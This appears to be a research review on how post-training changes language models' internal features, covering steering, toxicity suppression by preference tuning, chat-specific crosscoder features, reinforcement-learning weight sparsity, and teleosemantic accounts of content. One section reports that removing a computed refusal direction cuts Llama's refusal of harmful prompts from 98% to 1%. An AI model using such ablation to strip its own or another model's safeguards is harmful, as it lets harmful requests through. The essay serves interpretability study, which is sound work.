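| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
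| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The program steered only 12% of tokens in the best case. QwQ-32B is also the only reasoning model in the table that got its abilities from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards; the others learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For the Llama pair, in which Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, steering achieved almost nothing on the competition problems, although it closed 56% of the gap on easier, grade-school problems. Small differences in the table mean little, because the same base model scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in another. Steering closed the largest share of the gap on the competition problems for QwQ-32B, but that is a single model, and the order was reversed on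 the grade-school problems. There, with Qwen2.5-32B as the base, steering closed 57.9% of the gap to QwQ-32B and 81.8% of the gap to the distilled model, although both gaps were under 4 percentage points. So the results don't show whether reinforcement learning relies on existing skills more than distillation does.

Even in the best case, the type-specific vectors produced only part of the gain. The general vector alone raised the base model's accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, 13.4 of the 21 points that steering added. Venhoff and colleagues found that this vector mostly changes the style of the answers, making them more self-contained and more like a teacher's explanation. Adding the type-specific vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and adding random vectors in their place gave 77.2%. Using the right vectors at the right moments therefore added roughly the last 7 points. The reasoning model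 also chose among the candidate tokens, so it contributed more than the timing of each step.

Venhoff's team concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. But a feature's triggers determine when it becomes active. If a base model has a feature that makes it check its last result, and reinforcement learning changes only the situations in which this feature is active, then the feature has been retuned, because it keeps its readout but gets new triggers. In the backtracking case, the readout changed instead.

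Both accounts can be true of the same network, because connecting an earlier feature to a later one reroutes the earlier feature and retunes the later one. The direction that Ward's team found might be an earlier feature that training connected to a later feature which already produced backtracking when active. Neither experiment tests for such a connection. The steered base models show the same behaviour, but this does not show that reasoning models use the same directions, because the researchers found the steering vectors by optimising the base model's output.

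### Capabilities that fine-tuning hides

Early evidence that old computations survive fine-tuning came from small artificial tasks. Jain and colleagues looked for wrappers in two kinds of transformer. They compiled one from a hand-written program, so that they knew what each part did, and trained the other on strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned both on the letter-counting task, in which a model that counts a's has to learn to count b's.

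After fine-tuning the trained models with small update steps, the researchers removed the 5 to 15 neurons that most interfered with the old task. This restored the model's accuracy at counting a's and lowered its accuracy at counting b's. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the middle layers. In the compiled models, whose attention patterns are easy to interpret, the fine-tuned model still attended to the a's when its task was to count b's. The old counter still responded to the same inputs but was used for a new task, which makes this an unusually clear case of rerouting.

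However, the design of the experiment favoured that outcome. Adding a constant to the old count was enough to get every training example right, and the learning rate for the trained models was a tenth or a hundredth of its average in pretraining. When the researchers removed the fixed relation between the two letters and used the larger learning rate, the compiled model's attention pattern changed. No constant would have worked in that case, so the model could lower its loss only by computing something else. Light training tends to keep an old feature when a simple change to how it is used solves the task, but these experiments don't measure how often that is possible in post-training.

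Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on their original task. Models that had often counted both letters in pretraining recovered that task within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model, which had learned to count b's in pretraining and was now learning to count a's, needed 4,500 steps and the larger learning rate.

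They found a similar pattern in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. At the start of retraining in one version of the experiment, an automatic classifier found twists in 12% of stories from both the fine-tuned model and a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps, the share had risen to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 300 steps it was 69% against 44%, and the control caught up only after 3,000 steps. Something from pretraining evidently survived and made relearning faster. The return of the twists shows only that the behaviour came back, but probes also found that the middle layers of these models still contained information about twists.

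Preference tuning can hide a behaviour in a different way, by making the feature behind it less active. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimisation to make GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, less toxic. They gave it pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic, and trained it to favour the ordinary one. To see what had changed, they looked at the neurons in its feed-forward layers, whose combined output is

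MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Neuron i has two weight vectors, kᵢ and vᵢ. Its activity is σ(kᵢ · x), where x is the incoming activation vector and σ reduces negative values to about zero. The neuron then adds vᵢ, scaled by this activity, to the model's activations. So kᵢ helps produce the neuron's signal, and vᵢ determines how that signal affects later activations.

The researchers trained a toxicity probe that classified comments with 94% accuracy, then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors vᵢ were most similar to the probe's direction. Several of these vectors promoted swear words and insults.

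Preference tuning cut the model's average toxicity score, as measured by an automated tool, from 0.453 to 0.208, but it barely changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, including the vectors k and v of each toxic neuron. These neurons became less active on the test prompts because many small changes elsewhere in the network added up to a shift δ in the activation vector x. A neuron's input was now (x + δ) · k = x · k + δ · k. If δ · k is negative, it can bring the sum close to zero or below it, so the neuron barely activates even though k and v have hardly changed.

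After preference tuning, the toxic neurons studied by Lee and colleagues write along the same directions as before, but prompts that used to activate them strongly now activate them less. Lee and colleagues describe the model as bypassing these neurons, which could wrongly suggest that the neurons respond as before and that the model has stopped using their output. In the terms used for other features, preference tuning retuned the neurons and left their immediate readout alone. Further upstream, the change may well be rerouting, since earlier features now contribute to the shift δ.

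In this comparison, the researchers measured activity while each model wrote 20 tokens of its own. The tuned model wrote milder text, which may itself have activated the toxic neurons less. A second test avoids this problem by giving both models the same text. The researchers took 295 prompts after which the original GPT-2 would produce a particular swear word as its next token, and tracked the word's probability through the layers of both models. The tuned model's layers promoted the word far less. This confirms a change inside the network, although the test measures the word's probability and not the activity of the selected neurons.

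It is also unclear how much of the fall in toxicity these neurons explain. The study selected 128 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 feed-forward neurons (24 layers of 4,096). Lee's team showed that the old behaviour can return, so preference tuning had not removed the model's capacity for it. But neurons that can bring a behaviour back were not necessarily the main reason it went away. Settling this would require holding only these neurons at their original levels in the tuned model and measuring how much of the toxicity returns.

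### Old components in new tasks

Fine-tuning can also improve a model at a task that is absent from its new training data. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and end with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes ("Box F contains the"). Llama-7B completed 66% of these correctly, while two versions fine-tuned for arithmetic completed 82%.

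The researchers traced the base model's answers to 72 attention heads that work together as a circuit. Some heads find the position of the right box in the list, others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to fetch the object. To test this account, the researchers copied the activity of the position heads from a prompt about different boxes. The model then tended to name the object in its own list at the same position as the box queried in the other prompt. The heads were therefore passing along the box's position in the list rather than its letter or the object itself.

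They then ran each fine-tuned model with every head except these 72 held at its average output. The two arithmetic models kept 89% and 88% of their accuracy, and a version of Llama-7B trained on conversations kept 97%. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost nothing. The heads also played the same roles as in the base model. However, the circuit identifies only which heads are involved, and their weights may have changed. The researchers also left all the feed-forward layers switched on. When they searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72, so fine-tuning had kept the old method and brought in more components to carry it out.

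Prakash and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to comparing directions. They gave the base model and an arithmetic model the same prompt, and copied the output of selected heads from the arithmetic model into the base model. Copying the output of the object-fetching heads raised the base model's accuracy to that of the arithmetic model. The base model's later layers could evidently use the fine-tuned activations, which is good evidence that both models encode the information along similar directions. In the notation of the one-feature model, the new feature h′ gives the full improvement even with the old readout u.

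This does not show where the improvement began, because the object-fetching heads come last in the circuit and their output already includes any earlier improvements from fine-tuning. Copying the heads that pass on the position also helped, though less. The experiments show the same components, compatible directions and broadly the same triggers, since the heads still respond to position. The features are also still used in the same way, so fine-tuning improved the existing entity-tracking mechanism without repurposing its features or rerouting their readout.

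Lin's (2024) study *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* offers weaker evidence of the same kind. GPT-2 had to compare two numbers and answer "left" or "right", and a cue at the start of the prompt determined which two numbers to compare. A pretrained model needed about a tenth as many examples as one trained from scratch. The pretrained model also depended most on heads in its later layers, whereas the model trained from scratch came to depend on heads in its first layer. Lin suggests that the later heads do general language work learned in pretraining. The evidence is largely qualitative and comes from a single task. Disabling a head shows that the model depends on it, but not that the head still does what it did before fine-tuning.

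In language models we rarely know in advance which features a new task requires. In modular arithmetic we do. This is arithmetic on a clock face, here with 31 positions, so that 20 + 15 = 4. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks on modular addition until they solved pairs of numbers they had not seen. Such networks represent each number as an angle on a circle, at a few different frequencies, and add the angles. If θ and φ are the angles for the two numbers at one frequency, then

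cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

cos(θ − φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ

Subtraction needs the same sines and cosines as addition but combines them with a different sign. Other new tasks need no new combinations. To compute (a + b + 7) mod 31, or to relabel the answers according to a fixed scheme, the network can keep all its hidden features and change only the final readout. Networks trained on addition learned these tasks 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than networks starting from scratch. This fits rerouting well, but it doesn't establish that the features stayed the same, because training could change all the weights and learning speed is only a measure of behaviour.

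Results for subtraction were less uniform and depended on how widely the network spread its computation of addition across neurons. Ordinary training concentrated the computation in part of the first hidden layer, leaving about 84 of the layer's 256 neurons with almost no influence on the next layer. The researchers also trained networks with a modified rule that gives every neuron a learning signal of the same size. These networks added by the same method but used almost all 256 neurons. The concentrated networks took 640 passes through the data on average to learn subtraction, compared with 1,540 for the distributed ones and 1,410 for networks starting from scratch.

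Both the concentrated and the distributed networks had learned the frequencies that subtraction needs, but only the concentrated ones learned subtraction faster than a network trained from scratch. To find out why, Sager and colleagues removed the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated networks. This did not affect their accuracy at addition, but learning subtraction then took 1,204 passes, compared with 652 with all neurons intact. The nearly unused neurons accounted for about two thirds of the advantage over distributed networks.

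To learn subtraction, the network reuses the frequencies but also builds new combinations of them, largely in neurons that did very little before, so this is not pure rerouting. Old features can also slow learning when the new task does not share their representation. Networks first trained on addition took between 1,800 and 2,020 passes to learn multiplication, while new networks took 1,200.

These tiny networks learned a single task, and a pretrained language model may have more or less spare capacity. Still, the result weakens the common argument that if a fine-tuned model learns or relearns something quickly, as in the experiments on letters and story twists, it already had the relevant features. In modular arithmetic, two networks both had the relevant features, but one learned more than twice as fast because it had spare neurons.

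## Experiments in which post-training alters or adds features

To study which features survive further training, researchers usually identify something in the base model, such as a circuit or a counter, and look for it again afterward. This method cannot reveal features that the base model lacks. Finding those requires comparing the two models without deciding in advance what to look for.

### Features that appear only after chat training

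Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, made such a comparison with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that learns from two models at once. It takes the activations of both models at the same layer on the same text and rewrites both as weighted sums of its entries. Entry j has a single strength fⱼ(x) on text x, which applies to both models, but a separate direction for each. If bⱼ is its direction in the base model and cⱼ its direction in the chat model, then, up to a constant vector,

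base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) bⱼ

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) cⱼ

An entry that helps to reconstruct only the chat model has no use for bⱼ, whose length should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort the entries by comparing the two lengths:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)]

An entry counts as chat-only if Δⱼ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Δⱼ does not depend on where the directions point, so a shared entry means that the same inputs trigger something in both models, but its direction may have changed.

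Minder's team compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at the middle layer. With the standard training loss, the crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only entries, most of which were artefacts. This loss penalises each entry's strength times the summed lengths of its two directions. If a feature is present but weaker in the base model, keeping a short bⱼ may increase the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. Training then shrinks bⱼ to zero, leaving the base model's version of the feature in the reconstruction error. The penalty is also the same whether one shared entry represents a feature or a chat-only entry and a base-only entry represent it separately. The team found such pairs, with directions that matched exactly.

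To detect these artefacts, they took each supposedly chat-only entry and found the multiple β of fⱼ(x)cⱼ that best fitted the base model's activations. They then divided β by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that only the chat model has the entry, and a ratio near 1 means that both models do. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps the strongest entries across a batch of text and does not penalise length, so duplicates take up places that other entries could use. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed the test.

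Many of the surviving features are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to requests for harmful instructions, to unethical stereotypes or to false statements by the user. About 40% are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

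These entries also affect what the chat model writes. The researchers added the entries' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions still diverged from the chat model's own. Near the start of the response, adding the more chat-specific half of the entries removed 50% of the divergence, and adding the other half removed 6%. The whole dictionary removed 78% there and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed slightly more divergence than the dictionary did, which means that much of what chat training changed has no labelled entry.

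In the notation of the one-feature model, this experiment keeps the readout fixed at u′ and changes h to h′. It shows that the new activations matter to the new readout, but it doesn't measure how much of the total difference between the models comes from the later layers.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one with new triggers. Suppose the base model has a feature for false statements in encyclopaedia articles, and chat training makes it respond to false statements by users as well. The feature is then active on a user's false statement only in the chat model. Because the two models share one strength for each entry, the crosscoder needs an extra entry for these inputs, and that entry will be classed as chat-only. The surviving entries are therefore evidence that chat training changed more than the readout at this layer, either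 by retuning old features or by adding new ones, but they don't show which.

### Which directions carry over

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested particular directions by comparing base models with fully post-trained "instruct" models and with models given only supervised fine-tuning, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families.

Du and colleagues first used activation patching to study where models store factual knowledge. They replaced a model's activations for a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", at one layer and token with those for a true one, "The city of Paris is in France". If this moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE", they counted that location as storing the knowledge. In the Llama family, maps of these locations correlated at about 0.98 or higher between the base and post-trained models. They then copied activations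 between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and develops new ones. The failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because any unfamiliar component in a copied vector could disrupt the base model's later layers.

The truthfulness direction transferred almost perfectly from the base model to the instruct model. Du's team computed it as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. On six datasets, a probe built from the base model classified the instruct model's activations with an accuracy less than 4 percentage points from that of the instruct model's own probe. The base model's direction was also as effective as the instruct model's own direction at steering the instruct model's verdicts.

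Refusal behaved differently. The researchers computed a direction for it in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They added the direction on new harmless prompts to induce refusals, and removed it on harmful prompts to prevent them. For Llama, the share of responses that refused was:

| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Own direction | Supervised model's direction | Base model's direction |
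|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, harmless | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| Supervised, harmless | 1% | 100% | – | 85% |
| Instruct, harmless | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Base, harmful | 21% | 17% | – | – |
| Supervised, harmful | 99% | 79% | – | 99% |
| Instruct, harmful | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |

Du and colleagues summarise this by saying that the refusal direction changes during post-training and transfers poorly from base to post-trained models. The instruct model fits that summary, but the supervised model fits it less well, since the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing the base direction had no effect on the supervised model, but removing the model's own direction had little effect either.

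Different developers trained the supervised and instruct models from the same base, so the supervised model is not an earlier stage of the instruct model. Yet its refusal direction induces refusals in the instruct model almost as well as the instruct model's own. The two directions would be unlikely to match if each training run had created one from scratch, so both runs probably drew on something in the shared base model, although similar training data may have helped. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which refusal directions from instruct models worked in base models. Some base models therefore already have later weights that turn activity along this direction into a refusal, but harmful requests don't produce that activity. Refusal would then be partly a case of retuning, the reverse of backtracking, in which the readout changed.

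The direction extracted from the base model produces refusals in the base model but hardly any in the instruct model, which is also evidence of rerouting, since the instruct model no longer uses the direction in the same way. The base direction may mostly represent harmful subject matter, because a difference of means picks up whatever distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. A low similarity between two such directions could then mean that the method found two different features rather than one feature whose direction changed.

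### Drift under supervised and reinforcement training

An early warning about altered features came from research on image models. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that fine-tuning a whole network can distort what it learned in pretraining and make it less accurate on inputs unlike its new training data. The one-feature model suggests how this can happen. If y = uh and L is the loss, the gradient that reaches the feature is

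dL/dh = u · dL/dy

The readout helps determine how training changes pretrained features. A classifier for a new task usually starts with a random readout, so training at first pushes these features in arbitrary directions. Language models normally keep their pretrained output layer in post-training, which makes this source of distortion smaller.

How much a language model's activations drift seems to depend on the kind of post-training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained two by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions, using solutions written with extended "thinking" for one and without it for the other. They trained the third by reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on the correct answers.

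To measure drift, the researchers found the two directions along which each layer's activations vary most and recorded the activations' average position along them. They averaged these positions over all layers and calculated the distance between the original model's average and the trained model's.

| Training | Drift, mathematics | Drift, other reasoning | Drift, non-reasoning tasks | Score, non-reasoning tasks |
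|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |
| Supervised, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |

Huan and colleagues conclude that supervised training disturbs the model's internal representations and that reinforcement learning preserves them. The drift figures support this on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The supervised models lost most on the non-reasoning tasks, which include conversation and instruction following, and on which the base model scored 45.7%. The drift figures don't explain that loss. The supervised model trained on thinking drifted barely further than the reinforcement-learning model but scored 32 points lower. It also scored lower than the other supervised model, which had drifted three times as far.

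The measure tracks only the average of the activations. Adding the same vector to every activation would produce a large drift even if each feature still rose and fell on the same inputs. Many features could also start responding to different inputs without changing the average. The study is therefore stronger evidence that supervised training on another model's text causes a larger overall shift in the network than it is evidence of damage to particular features.

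In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training with seven algorithms they class as reinforcement learning, including preference-tuning methods such as direct preference optimisation. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

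The researchers then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models performed at least as well as those from the first runs, and all their weights matched to within 0.0001. The changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, so reinforcement learning had not adjusted only the last few layers.

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the gradients reach most weights, but rounding erases any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight it applies to. Reinforcement learning usually takes very small steps, so most updates fall below this limit. The paper cites an experiment in which training at higher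 precision eliminated the sparsity. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the changes again with a test designed for bfloat16. They found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the methods is therefore robust, but some of the weights counted as unchanged had updates too small for the format to record.

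Sparse updates can still change features. Consider a neuron with 4,096 incoming weights. If training alters 14% of them, the neuron has about 570 new weights, and its input changes by

Σᵢ δᵢ xᵢ

where δᵢ is the change in weight i, xᵢ is the activation it multiplies, and the sum runs over the altered weights. On inputs for which δᵢ and xᵢ mostly have the same sign, hundreds of tiny changes add up, and the neuron may become active where it used to be silent. On other inputs they cancel out. The neuron then has new triggers although 86% of its weights are the same.

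Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates have over 99% of the maximum possible rank, whereas a rank-one update depends on only one direction in the activations. A sparse matrix can still have full rank. In a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, changing only the diagonal affects 0.02% of the entries but can rescale every coordinate. High rank does not prove that training made many important changes, because tiny components add as much to the rank as large ones. Rounding most entries of a low-rank update to zero would also usually produce a high-rank matrix.

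### Latent policy states

Features may also stay the same while the order in which a model uses them changes. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, July 2026) looked for such changes in models' written reasoning. It compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B.

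They recorded the activation vector at the end of each sentence and used a separate network to compress it into a shorter vector zₜ, where t is the number of the sentence. They then assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states, for instance one for calculating and one for checking. State i gives way to state j with probability Tᵢⱼ, and the current state s determines how the vector moves:

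zₜ₊₁ = Aₛ zₜ + bₛ + noise

An algorithm estimates the states, the transition probabilities and each state's A and b from the recorded vectors. The resulting model is called a switching dynamical system. Its states describe how the activations move, and need not correspond to any single direction or component. Some states corresponded to recognisable stages of reasoning, such as expressing uncertainty or giving the final answer.

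Harrasse's team reports that reasoning training most consistently increased what they call transition structure, the average distance between a state's transition probabilities and a uniform distribution. But this measure depends heavily on two others. Suppose there are K states, the model stays in its current state with probability p, and each possible switch has a probability below 1/K. The distance is then exactly p − 1/K. The published averages fit this formula closely:

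| Model | Effective number of states (K) | Probability of staying (p) | Reported distance | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
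| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The smaller Qwen models came to use more states, while the Llama model stayed longer in the states it had, so the consistent rise in "structure" combines two different changes. On grade-school problems that both versions of a model solved, with the number of states fixed at five, the reasoning versions stayed in each state longer. For Qwen-14B, the average was 8.65 sentences in the reasoning version and 2.86 in the base version. Base and reasoning models therefore differ in more than how many answers they get right.

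The researchers also tried to induce the reasoning model's states in base models. Every 20 tokens, they estimated which of these states the base model was in and nudged its activations towards the most likely next state. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight earlier attempts. Given eight new attempts with the nudges, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of these grade-school problems and 24% of the competition problems, while Llama-8B solved 46% and 33%.

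The baseline is zero only because the researchers selected problems the base model had already failed. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, and at least one of eight more unsteered attempts will succeed 57% of the time. A fair baseline would need fresh, unsteered attempts at the same problems. The researchers also applied the nudges at the models' final layers, so even a real gain would be little evidence about features in the middle layers.

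Harrasse and colleagues are inconsistent on whether the states are new. In one appendix they call the structured dynamics "not a pre-existing property of the base model", but elsewhere they say training strengthens structure that was already there. Their comparison across models favours the second description, because most of the dynamics carry over. When they used a system fitted to the base model to predict the reasoning model's activations, the predictive fit was 25.1% lower than with the reasoning model's own system. The loss was 17.4% in the other direction.

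The study is evidence of a new ordering but does not test for new features. Each model also processed its own answers, so a reasoning model that writes several sentences of checking in a row will stay in a checking state throughout them, even if it has the same features as its base model.

### Can reinforcement learning exceed the base model's reach?

A separate dispute concerns whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

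pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. The success rate within k attempts therefore measures whether a model can solve a problem at all when k is large, and how reliably it solves it when k = 1.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning do better than their base models when allowed few attempts per problem, but often worse when allowed many. They report that the base models could already generate the trained models' lines of reasoning, and they treat the base model as an upper bound on the trained model's reasoning ability. They found that distillation, by contrast, can introduce new patterns of reasoning from the teacher model.

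The pass@k curves from before and after training can cross when training helps on some problems and hurts on others. For example, if training raises the chance of success on one problem from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.01 to 0.0001, average pass@1 rises from about 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a milder crossover for Qwen3-14B, with pass@1 up by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 down from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls its result decisive, but a single problem in a set of 30 would account for the drop.

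Liu and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argued in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Later work suggests that there are both gains and losses, which can be missed in averages. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including problems from a benchmark outside the training data, but the trained model could no longer solve some that the base model could. The total number of solvable problems could therefore fall even as the model solved new ones. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

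The paper describes the newly solved problems as ones the base model "cannot reach at all". This is too strong, because a problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. In principle, a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so any limit on what it can write depends on how many attempts we allow.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new lines of reasoning by improving the simpler steps within them. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. More reliable steps can therefore let the model solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, which could explain how both sides of the debate find evidence.

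Resolving this dispute would not settle what happened to the features. If training only makes the base model's rare correct answers more common, the trained model might still use a new error-detecting feature to favour correct answers over incorrect ones. If the trained model does solve problems that its base could not, it might do so by using old features in a new order. The backtracking model that Ward and colleagues studied was trained by distillation, which can take a model beyond its base's abilities, according to Yue and colleagues. Yet a direction from its base model still made it backtrack.

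*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning. It concludes that reinforcement learning improved behaviour by changing the final output distribution and did not reshape these representations. This supports rerouting, but only for one kind of feature in one domain.

### When the preserved-feature picture fails

Longer training makes it less safe to assume that features have survived. In the reinforcement-learning runs that *Sparsity Curse* (2026) examined, the share of altered weights grew as training continued, even though accuracy rose and fell. But the number of steps alone is a poor guide to whether features have survived. After thousands of steps, 86% of R1-Zero's weights were unchanged. In an experiment by Harrasse and colleagues, however, Llama-3.1-8B went from using two latent states on competition problems to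 nine within the first quarter of a supervised run. Step size also matters, because larger steps make more updates big enough not to be rounded away.

The source of the training text may matter more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates were sparse mainly when a model trained on text close to what it would have written itself. Penalties for diverging from the starting model had little effect on sparsity. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers also produced sparse updates. Supervised training on text from people or other models, which normally includes distillation, usually requires larger changes. Individual features, such as the backtracking direction, can survive even this kind of training.

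Features are also likely to change when the new task depends on distinctions that mattered little in pretraining. Predicting web text rewards a model for tracking which statements are true, and post-training left the truthfulness direction almost unchanged. Pretraining gives much less reward for tracking whether a question is about the model itself or whether the model should refuse a request. For these distinctions, Minder and colleagues found features specific to the chat model, and Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction no longer worked.

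## Whether a new use gives a feature a new content

If post-training only reroutes a feature, the same inputs still trigger it, but the network uses it differently. Whether the feature's content changes depends on what determines content, which philosophers disagree about. For example, if a household smoke detector is connected to a siren meant to warn of fires, burnt toast causes false alarms. If the detector is then connected to an extractor fan instead, burnt toast correctly starts the fan. The detector's signal may have changed in meaning from "fire" to "smoke", or it may have meant "smoke" all along.

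Accountants often write losses in brackets, so that (450) means −450. Suppose a base model has a feature that is active on any number after an opening bracket, and that pretraining kept it because it helps predict the closing bracket. Post-training then rewards correct totals, and later weights begin to use the feature to subtract the number. The feature is still active on the same inputs. It might still represent that the number is in brackets, or it might now represent that the amount is a loss. These two contents don't cover the same cases. A note reference such as (3) activates the feature but isn't a loss, and a loss written with a minus sign doesn't activate it.

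The main theories that answer this question belong to teleosemantics, the family of views on which content depends on function. Philosophers developed these theories for organisms. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the relevant functions need not come from biological evolution alone, and Goldstein and Levinstein propose that training takes the place of natural selection.

### Content from the producer

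Karen Neander bases a representation's content on the mechanism that produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a sensory state represents C if the system that produces the state was selected for producing it in response to C. "In response to" is causal, so C must have helped to cause the state. Because causes come in chains, she adds a second condition. For example, an object causes light to reach the eye, and the light causes the visual state. The state represents the object rather than the light if the system was selected for responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

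Frogs flick their tongues at small, dark, moving things, which are often food. On Neander's theory, the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. It doesn't represent food, because nutritional value has no effect on the frog's visual system, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity the system never had. On this theory, a frog with brain damage that snaps at an experimenter's hand makes a visual mistake, but a frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet doesn't.

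This suggests an argument that rerouting leaves content alone:

1. A feature's content is the condition that its producer was selected to respond to.
2. In pure rerouting, the producer responds to the same inputs as before.
3. What the producer was selected to respond to depends on past selection, which a new consumer can't change.
4. So the feature has the same content as before.

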